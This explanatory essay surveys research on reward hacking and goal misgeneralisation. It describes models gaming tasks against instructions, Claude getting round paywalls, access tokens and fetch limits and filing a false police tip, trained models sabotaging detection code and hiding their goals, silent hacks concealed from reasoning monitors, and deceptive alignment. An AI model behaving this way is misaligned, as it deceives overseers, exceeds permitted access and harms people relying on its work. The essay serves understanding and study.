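### Telling the model not to

Clearer instructions help, but only partly. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added a sentence forbidding the specific exploit in each setting, the overall rate of exploiting fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less in the programming settings. The researchers could also write more precise instructions than most users could, because they already knew what the exploit was. A user who didn't know could only ask the model in general terms not to cheat.

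They also gave the models a permitted alternative to gaming the task. In the data-entry setting, they told each model to skip any task it could not do, and gaming fell to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for every other model. Across the three settings with an impossible task, offering an alternative greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but gaming by the other models stayed the same or rose slightly.

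Some models ignore even a direct prohibition. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* adapted tasks from METR and another testing group. It found that o3 gamed these tasks far more than four other models did, often against explicit instructions. It also found that small changes in wording could alter the results considerably, so any single reported rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

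### Unintended actions on real websites

All of these are tests, and models may behave differently when something is at stake. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites while Anthropic was testing them or using them for its own work. It groups the cases into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

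Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a homicide tip through a police department's website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

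Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little harm and were much less serious than the cybersecurity test incidents it had reported over the summer. That seems a fair description of the damage, although a false tip about a homicide could have wasted an investigator's time. Anthropic still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

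The cases differ in how clearly Claude went against someone's wishes. When an owner charges a fee or requires an access token, a visitor can tell that the owner does not want to give the data away. A limit in a fetching tool is more ambiguous, because a developer may have set it for safety or may just not have bothered to raise it. A person who wasn't sure of the reason could ask.

### Why they do it

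Gui thinks the searching is a learned shortcut. Developers build many training tasks from public projects, and if they forget to remove the later history, a model that looks for the answer there earns the reward. The model then keeps searching even when there is no answer to find. This would explain why different models used similar commands, and it fits the large increase in gaming after training on programming tasks. But Gui did not see the companies' training data, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say that without that data they cannot separate habits that training rewarded from the general style of reasoning that training produces.

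Some failures come from misunderstanding, as an experiment with gridworlds from 2017 illustrates. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these small test worlds into text and had four language models act in them for 100 episodes per model in each world. The prompts described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal. The most informative world is the boat race, where stepping back and forth on one arrow earns visible reward but adds nothing to the hidden score.

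| Model | Did the prompt state the goal? | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Smaller Qwen2.5 models, trained on the visible reward | No | about 22 | about 0 |

The first result, which Çağatan and Zhao describe as a clear exploit, looks more like a failure to work out what the task required. A model that exploited the arrows would have earned plenty of visible reward, but Qwen3-235B-Instruct lost points on both measures, and telling it to complete laps helped a great deal. GPT-5-mini is a mixed case. In one run it got stuck between two squares after 36 steps and remarked that it was going back and forth, but carried on. With more reasoning, its hidden score rose to 21.2.

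Only the trained models in the last row show the pattern of gaming. They earned almost as much visible reward as the best driver but made no progress round the track. Before training, they did badly on both measures. In another of the worlds, a prompt encouraged the model to question the obvious move, but the model still settled on a forbidden shortcut, only later.

Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. One world tests whether an agent will avoid a square that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the square for an object to collect and walked into it. When the world switched the model off, the model concluded that it must have picked up the object.

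Ambiguity differs from misunderstanding because the instruction itself allows more than one reading. If ambiguity were the whole explanation, adding a sentence that ruled out the exploit would end the gaming. In the sales setting, this nearly happened. The models may not have realised that the sales were invalid, or they may have realised it and the prohibition gave them a stronger reason to avoid such sales. The same remedy reduced gaming much less in the programming settings, so ambiguity cannot be the main cause there.

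The remaining explanation is that models persist in trying to complete the task. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals of its own, but had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task. Persistence would explain why models in Gui's experiment started honestly and turned to searching when they got stuck, and why Claude got around restrictions instead of reporting that it could not get the data. If this explanation is right, models should also game less when they have an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's and xAI's models gamed less, but the others did not.

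Persistence and learned shortcuts are hard to tell apart because training that rewards only success tends to teach both. Some models may also treat a test as a puzzle in which any method is allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, for example, that in the summer's incidents Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation when it was really on the internet. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* argues that observing behaviour alone will become less and less adequate for choosing between such explanations, because more of them are plausible for more capable models.

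The strength of the objection that an intelligent system would understand people depends on which explanation is right. Misunderstanding and ambiguity should become less common as models improve, as Pinker would expect. Learned shortcuts and excessive persistence may not, because they can occur even when the model understands what people want.

### Newer models and written rules

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception in Gui's experiment. Its only flagged action in 60 runs was to check installed packages for a task about a faulty build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. People had caught earlier Claude models reading later fixes in a public programming test, and Gui concludes that Anthropic has since solved this problem. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that made such attempts in 5 percent of runs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none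 in 60 independent runs.

Anthropic's tests show progress. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, the failure rate in one test of agents fell from 25 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8 percent. In a harder test, which started the model with part of a reply already written, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail.

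In Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview, fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses involved getting round a restriction. At that rate, a million responses could still include up to a hundred such cases. This may be why Anthropic does not rely on the model's good behaviour alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person.

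Developers also train models to follow written codes of conduct, which goes further than adding a sentence to a prompt. OpenAI and Apollo Research, another AI-testing organisation, measured the effect of this training in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, a short set of principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They also trained both models to reason about the principles before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

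The trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert action less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being tested.

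## How training can teach a goal nobody specified

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained on a correct reward learns a different goal from the one its designer intended. This can happen because training adjusts a system according to its behaviour, and two goals can produce the same behaviour in every training situation. Both goals then earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the intended one. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change.

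We can distinguish a misgeneralised goal from a flawed specification by scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward. When a goal has misgeneralised, the bad behaviour gets a low score. The boat in CoastRunners would still get a high score for circling in its lagoon, so the fault in that case was in the reward.

### Natural selection and birth control

In the 2018 Nautilus interview, Soares compared training with natural selection, which rewarded reproduction but produced people who use birth control. He concluded that developers could reward an AI system for the behaviour they want and punish it for the rest, yet end up with a system whose goals are only loosely related to that behaviour. He expected such "surface-level methods" to fail for highly capable systems, though he thought engineers could design around the problem with a fair amount of extra work.

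The comparison with evolution is right on its main point. Selection could act only on what our ancestors did. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and loved their children left many descendants without wanting descendants as such. Contraception later let people have sex without having children.

As a forecast it is weaker. Evolution changes genomes, and a genome does not contain an adult's desires, which take shape over years of experience. Training changes the very numbers that produce an AI system's behaviour, so it probably has a more direct influence on what the system ends up pursuing. Developers can also watch the results. Nobody could put contraceptives into the ancestral environment to see what people would do with them, but an AI company can try a model in unfamiliar situations and add those situations to its training. And no early human had the concept of genetic fitness,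 so selection could hardly have produced a desire for it, whereas a language model does have some concept of what its developers want. (It also has a concept of what its grader rewards, which causes trouble of its own.)

Evolution is also a single case. It shows that this kind of failure is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in machines.

### The coin at the end of the level

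*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard demonstration, which uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach.

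The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it tended to miss the coin and carry on to the end. Unlike the gridworld agents that ran into the lava, which had become bad at their task, the CoinRun agent remained good at something other than what the reward had been for.

The researchers also trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over just the last fifth of each level, so quite small changes can be enough. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy. An agent trained in the ordinary levels went on learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, and it came to pursue the coin even though it received no rewards there.

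The researchers could use all these remedies because they knew which two things had always gone together in training. Outside an experiment, developers have to discover the coincidence first. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program meant to detect pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

### Outer and inner alignment

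The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2019. Training searches for a program that scores well, and the paper deals with the special case where that program also searches, considering possible plans and choosing the best by its own standard, which nobody wrote. Outer alignment is a match between the training objective and what the designers want, and inner alignment is a match between the training objective and the learned program's own objective.

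In this strict sense, the CoinRun agent may not have an inner alignment problem, because it may simply have learned to move right without comparing plans. The term is now often used more loosely for any gap between a system's design and its behaviour, and that use does cover the agent.

Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. If a system has acquired a goal its developers did not intend and understands that it is in training, it has a reason to behave exactly as they wish, because training would otherwise change that goal. It also has a reason to stop once training can no longer change the goal. Good behaviour during training would therefore not be evidence against deceptive alignment.

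The two kinds of failure can be clearly separated in CoinRun because the reward there is certainly correct. Rewards for language models usually have flaws, so both kinds can occur in the same training run.

### Learned cheating that spread

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described such a run in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a language model at an early stage of training and taught it some ways to cheat on programming tests, using either specially written documents or its prompt. One trick was to end the program early with the code that signals success, so that the tests never ran. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. They chose tasks that were open to such tricks.

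The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious people in test scenarios. It reasoned about concealing its goals in around half of its responses to simple questions about them. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs.

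The model cheated because the flawed tests rewarded it, but no reward in the training had favoured the sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent.

The researchers got a larger effect in some runs by adding a line to the training prompt that said cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent, even though the tricks and the rewards were the same as before. The researchers' explanation is that a language model first learns from text in which people who cheat when they shouldn't tend to do other bad things as well, so training it to cheat also pushes it towards those other things. Cheating with permission doesn't have the same associations, just as bluffing at cards doesn't suggest that someone is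 a liar.

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks that were easy to exploit, so their figures don't show how often ordinary training leads to sabotage. Permitting a model to cheat also doesn't stop it from cheating. Højmark and colleagues call permission a partial remedy and cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

### Siding with the grader

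A model can learn from training to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning any particular trick. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking is harder to fix than the CoinRun agent's mistake. Moving the coin during training fixes that mistake because an agent that runs to the end of the level then stops earning reward. A reward-seeker would work out that collecting the coin still earned reward, and would do so wherever the coin was. As long as it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it does as well in training as a model with the goals its developers intended, so making the training more varied doesn't correct it.

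To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about their grader by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. The documents described what various parties preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences. The researchers did not put this information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

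At first they described only one party's preference, which did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers feature f, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

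gap = R(grader prefers f, users do not) − R(users prefer f, grader does not),

where R is the share of the model's answers that have feature f. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons, the researchers converted R to log-odds, so that a feature which was already very common or very rare could still register a change. As a check, they trained three models to please a known party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right one each time.

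They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the preference for one over the other changed little.

The most striking result involves a model that has promised a supervisor it will be honest, but can finish its task only by breaking that promise.

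| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the belief that finishing is rewarded hardly changed its behaviour, but the belief that honesty is rewarded did. This suggests that the honesty of a model of this kind depends on the grader, and that the model can look very honest when the grader rewards honesty.

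These were not released models, and nearly all the tests involved programming, where training pressure is strong and it is often obvious what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

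Learned cheating was also linked to a larger shift towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seekers

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework quantifies training pressures that researchers had mostly discussed qualitatively. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposes a hypothesis about one such pressure, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If this is right, the variety that fixed the CoinRun agent could also encourage reward-seeking.

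The reasoning starts from how training makes a behaviour more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for a common training method that generates several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With each batch of attempts, a behaviour gains

Δθ = c × π × A.

Here θ is the logarithm of the behaviour's weight in the model's choices, c is a constant that depends on the training recipe, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and A is how far above average those attempts score. If two behaviours have the same advantage A, but one appears in 20 percent of attempts and the other in 1 percent, the first gains 20 times as fast. The Beam team found that starting frequency and advantage together were a better predictor of how behaviours changed in training than starting frequency alone.

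A rare strategy therefore starts at a disadvantage. *Physics of RL* shows how training on varied tasks could make up for this. Its model divides attempts into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that rely on a habit suited to the task. The kind that earns more reward becomes more frequent. Both kinds also improve with practice, and practice on one task partly carries over to others.

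Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts during training and thinks about its grader in a tenth of them. If there is only one task, the local habit gets 9,000 rounds of practice and grader-reasoning gets 1,000. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 unrelated tasks, each local habit gets only 90 rounds. Grader-reasoning still gets 1,000, provided that what the model learns about graders on one task is useful on the rest. It may then become the better way to earn reward on all of them, and so spread. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking became dominant when there were enough environments, and the rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed.

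This assumes that reasoning about the reward gives some advantage on average and carries over to other tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay describes its model as unrealistic in several ways. For instance, in the model, getting better at a task through habit does not improve attempts that involve thinking about the grader. One reader objected that thinking about the grader may only add extra work on top of the local skill, in which case training should not favour it. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and is not reward-seeking.

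That last point makes the hypothesis less alarming. Trying to do what the user asked also works nearly everywhere, so varied training ought to favour that too. Reward-seeking probably has an advantage mostly on tasks where the grader rewards something the user would not want. If so, improving the graders would help more than making training less varied. The hypothesis would also fit the negative result on Olmo 3 if that model's training was less varied than o3's, but nobody has tested this explanation.

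### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Selection can also teach a model to leave things unsaid. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Dragan and Popa described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

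During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks with no mention of what the model was doing rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

If hacks rose in proportion to the suspicious features, there were about 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones fell from 888 to about 801. This estimate is rough because a suspicious feature is not always a hack, but it suggests that someone monitoring the run by reading the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while the problem got worse.

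In a comparable run at Google, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The model could learn to conceal its shortcuts without intending to and without anyone specifying that goal. It risked the penalty if it discussed a shortcut but kept the reward if it took one silently. About one in nine of its shortcuts was silent from the beginning, so training only had to make an existing pattern more common.

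### Goals or habits?

Some researchers doubt that "goal" is the right word for what training produces. A model can learn actions that earn reward without representing reward at all. *Physics of RL* notes that, in the extreme case, it could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence the models' actions. His example, borrowed from earlier work, is a robot that would tidy a room without any representation of a tidy room, because it grabs whatever its vision system labels as rubbish in the centre of its view.

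Part of the dispute is about terminology. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside a model that shape its behaviour, and does not claim that models feel desires. A reader of *Physics of RL* argued that its distinction confused whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it could change, though a system can do either without the other.

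But there is also a factual question, since goals and habits should lead to different behaviour in new circumstances.

| What happens | A habit would | A goal would |
|---|---|---|
| The system comes to believe that something else now earns reward | Continue until further training changes it | Redirect behaviour straight away |
| The usual method stops working | Lead to repetition or giving up | Lead to other methods with the same result |
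| The task is of an unfamiliar kind | Fade or misfire | Persist, by whatever means the task offers |

Psychologists have used a version of the first test on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing. If the rat presses less, it was pressing for the food, and if it carries on, it was acting from habit. Long training tends to turn lever-pressing into a habit. The opposite seems to have happened in o3, because the late version responded far more to a new belief about rewards than the early one did. By this test, the late version had something like a goal, at least in programming tasks.

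Evidence from inside models also supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behavior and reduced the reward it earned in training, so the model had been relying partly on that representation to earn reward.

The other cases are less clear. In CoinRun, a habit of moving right looks the same as a goal of reaching the end of the level. Levels where the agent starts at the right and the end is at the left would distinguish the two. Some of the coding models that searched a disk for a missing answer tried one place after another, which fits the second test, but a learned routine could do the same. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, misconduct appeared in unfamiliar tasks, which fits the third test. But a single line of permission in training removed most of it,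 so what spread was perhaps closer to a character trait than to a plan. Google's silent hacks can be explained without a goal.

Even if a model does pursue its grader's approval, it could value that approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish these motives, because both lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present. It would help to observe what a model does when it believes that no grader can affect it any longer, but it is hard to make a capable model believe this. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test, and submitted the code the user would have preferred.

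## Why misaligned goals make AI hard to use in security roles

An AI company that finds an unwanted goal in a model can usually delay the release and retrain it. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the people who protect computer networks may find one only when an opponent is already attacking. In 2018 several researchers wrote reports for the US defence community on what this meant for AI in security roles. The one that deals most directly with misaligned goals is *Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2018 primer for policymakers by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

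No single report makes the whole argument. Assembled from all of them, it goes roughly like this:

1. People's goals in security work are hard to measure.
2. A capable system can satisfy a measure in ways that nobody foresaw.
3. Opponents will look for the gap between the measure and the goal, and exploit it.
4. Nobody can rehearse a real conflict faithfully, so tests will miss some failures.
5. The designer, the commander and the user of a system are usually different people.
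6. The system can make mistakes quickly, and some of them will be impossible to undo.
7. Security organisations should therefore keep such systems out of this work, or limit them tightly.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the system would do worse than the soldiers, analysts or older machines it would replace. Several of the strongest objections are about that comparison.

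### A network with no malware and no users

Scharre and Horowitz imagine an AI system that defends a network against malware. The system could learn that people are a major source of malware and lock them out, or it could take a computer offline so that nothing can infect it. They call the lock-out a negative side effect and the disconnection reward hacking. The two problems are similar here, since in both cases the system keeps malware out by stopping the work that the network exists for.

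An example with invented figures shows why the fault is hard to repair. Suppose an office has 100 computers, and malware arrives only through things that staff open. If the system patches the computers (installs security updates) and lets people keep working, 3 computers are infected and 97 remain useful. If it disconnects every computer, there are no infections, but nobody can work. When the score subtracts a point for each infected computer, it is −3 for patching and 0 for disconnecting, so the system disconnects everything.

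The designer might respond by awarding a point for each clean computer that is running and connected. Disconnecting the computers then earns nothing, and patching them earns 97 points. But locking out every user earns 100, because the computers keep running and nobody can open an infected file. If the designer counts only computers with someone logged in, the system can let the staff log in and then block email, downloads and shared files.

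| How the score works | Patching | Disconnecting every computer | Locking out every user | Blocking email, downloads and shared files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus 1 for each infected computer | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus 1 for each clean computer that is running and connected | 97 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Plus 1 for each clean computer with someone logged in | 97 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| *Computers on which people can do their jobs* | 97 | 0 | 0 | Few |

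Even a designer who could count the useful computers directly would have to decide how bad an infection is. If each one costs w points, the score is

useful computers − w × infected computers.

Patching earns 97 − 3w, where w is the weight given to each infection, and disconnecting earns 0, so the system disconnects everything whenever w is more than about 32. A weight of 50 may well be right for an infection that lets a spy read secret files, though not for one that shows unwanted advertisements. Forbidding disconnection would not solve the problem, because a good administrator would disconnect computers if a virus were spreading fast. The score can also include only the infections that a scanner detects, so a system that controls the scanner can improve its score by scanning less. A separate scanner prevents this but still misses malware written to evade it.

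Staff would probably notice a total lock-out within minutes and have it reversed, which is roughly what Pinker said about engineering in general. A partial failure is harder to spot. Suppose all three infections come from the recruitment office, where five people have to open attachments from strangers. Under the score for clean, running computers, locking out those five earns 100 points, compared with 97 for patching. The other 95 people carry on as normal and the security figures look excellent, but the organisation can't hire anyone.

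### Failures that a better goal would not prevent

The 2018 reports discuss several other weaknesses of AI alongside misaligned goals. These need different remedies, as the same network shows.

| Problem | What happens on the network | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goal | The system identifies every threat correctly and still locks out the staff | A different score, or limits on what the system may do |
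| Brittleness | The system worked in an office but fails on a ship, where normal traffic looks different | Training on a wider range of networks |
| Spoofing | An attacker disguises a virus as a harmless file | A detector that is harder to fool |
| Hacking | An intruder takes control of the defence program | Ordinary computer security |
| Bias | Most of the training data came from one department, so the system suspects its staff too often | More representative data |

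One sign of a misspecified goal is that the failure would still happen if the sensors were accurate, nobody had tampered with anything and conditions matched those in training. The lock-out would still happen in that case. The categories overlap a little, because Scharre and Horowitz also use "bias" for something close to a misspecified goal: a goal that reflects its designers' preferences, such as a self-driving car that always obeys the speed limit even when keeping up with the traffic would be safer.

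The distinction affects what the evidence in these reports can show. One of their most striking demonstrations, a 3D-printed turtle that an image-recognition program labelled as a rifle, is a case of spoofing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, included the turtle in a white paper for the defence community in August 2018. The paper listed four dangers of military AI: fooling, hacking, accidental escalation and the unpredictability of reinforcement learning. It discussed reward hacking only under the last. The other three would be good reasons for caution even if no weapon ever engaged in reward hacking, so they do not show that misaligned goals are the main problem. *Artificial Intelligence and War*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, traces the errors of military AI to the training data, the algorithm or the user's interpretation of the result, and does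 not list the choice of goal as a separate source.

### What counts as success

Security work often succeeds when nothing happens, and nobody can count the attacks an opponent decided against. Scharre and Horowitz observe that machine learning can do very well when a task has a clear measure of performance, a limited range of options and plenty of real or simulated data, conditions that fighting a war rarely meets.

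Optimising some measures of security can even reduce it. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig argued that technological superiority is not the same as security. Superiority may deter an attack, but deterrence does not prevent accidents, and complicated new weapons make accidents more likely. A country that pursues superiority is in effect optimising a proxy for security.

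Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND Corporation paper based on three workshops, describe a case where doing the task well could defeat its purpose. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles on mobile launchers so that they can still retaliate after a surprise attack. An AI system that could find the launchers would leave a country unsure that it could retaliate, and that country might strike first or build more missiles. It might do so even if the system worked badly, as long as it believed the system worked well. A score that only counted the launchers found would not reflect these risks.

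Following the rules is another imperfect measure. In a March 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, Larry Lewis cited a study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, yet were never at fault. They obeyed the rules of the road but did not allow for other people's bad driving. Lewis concluded that autonomous weapons must comply with the laws of war, but compliance alone would not keep civilians safe.

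The best objection to this part of the argument, also from Lewis, is that people do badly at the same task. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. People also misread orders. After a Patriot air-defence missile shot down a British jet in Iraq, the US Army told its crews to take the system off automatic mode. According to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, one unit misunderstood an order and switched the mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died.

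Difficulty in measuring success is therefore not always a reason to prefer people, but human and AI errors may be distributed differently. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, an April 2018 Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, cites one analyst's point that people tend to make mistakes one at a time and in different ways, whereas AI systems can all fail at once in the same way. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each misjudge 1 percent of situations independently. About 10 of them will be wrong on any given occasion. If 1,000 copies of one program share a flaw that appears in 1 percent of situations, the average is the same, but the errors all come at once, on about one occasion in 100. An army can plan for a small, steady number of mistakes much more easily than for every copy failing together.

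### Surprising methods

Scharre and Horowitz used well-known cases, including the circling boat, the paused game of Tetris and the deleted answer files, to show that capable systems find unforeseen ways to satisfy a measure. EFF added an agent playing the video game Road Runner, which learned to get its character killed on the first level because it could earn more points there than on the second. These cases all come from games and simulations. Scharre and Horowitz's only example from a widely used product was the claim, which they qualified with "if true", that YouTube's recommendations pushed viewers towards extremist videos because such videos kept them watching.

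Horowitz himself gave a reason to doubt that such systems would reach the battlefield. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published a month before the primer, he argued that operators will use narrow AI only if it is at least as effective or reliable as what they already have. Senior officers' trust also depends on whether a technology's behavior is predictable and explainable.

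This probably keeps out systems that behave oddly in trials, but it works less well against a system that games the measure buyers use to judge it. A purchasing officer who compared two network defences by the number of clean, running computers would choose one that scored 100 over one that scored 97. Commanders may also want some surprise. The Congressional Research Service noted that unconventional moves like AlphaGo's could be an advantage in combat if they surprised the enemy.

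### Opponents who study the system

A flaw that would rarely matter in civilian life can matter a great deal once somebody looks for it. (Manheim and Garrabrant call this the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.) Scharre and Horowitz point to financial traders who manipulated share prices by exploiting how other firms' trading programs behaved. On the office network, an attacker who knew that the system locked out anyone with a suspicious file could send everyone harmless files that looked like viruses. The system would then lock everyone out, even though no computer was infected. The attack uses spoofing, but the flawed goal makes it more damaging. A system that gave proper weight to people's work would need stronger evidence before locking them out.

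Keeping the score secret may not help for long. Geist and Lohn warn that it is dangerous to assume that an enemy cannot get hold of an algorithm. They also describe an enemy that attacks because it believes it has found a pattern of missile launches that an AI adviser would classify as safe.

Armies were fooling human commanders long before AI. Some participants in the RAND workshops also thought that the ease of fooling AI could make war less likely. If a country is confident that it can hide its launchers from an enemy's AI, it has less reason to fear a surprise attack. But this benefits the opponents of the country that uses the system, which still has reason to doubt that the system will work.

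### Rehearsing a war

Developers of self-driving cars can test them on public roads, but Danzig told Breaking Defense that military tests cannot really replicate what an enemy will do, since the enemy is trying to do something unexpected. US Defense Department guidance required autonomous weapons to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Congressional Research Service doubted that anyone could anticipate all of those environments and enemy reactions. There are no real data on nuclear war, because no two countries have exchanged nuclear strikes. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says that no current model or simulation captures the full complexity of nuclear command during a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient.

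Geist and Lohn answer that people lack this data too, since no living general has fought a nuclear war. They also call imagining every attack in advance an "impossibly tall order," but point out that armed forces face this problem with every system they deploy.

An officer who trains on a poor simulation may learn bad tactics, but still doesn't want to lose a city, because that wish did not come from the simulation. A system trained by reinforcement learning may have got its goals from the simulation as well as its tactics. If winning the exercise always coincided with protecting the city, the training did not favor one goal over the other. The same thing happened with the CoinRun agent, which trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, so its training did not favor getting the coin over reaching the end. Wiener raised much the same worry in 1960 about machines that learn from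 war games. The difference between the officer and the AI system is smaller for a language model, which learns a good deal about what people care about before anyone trains it to fight.

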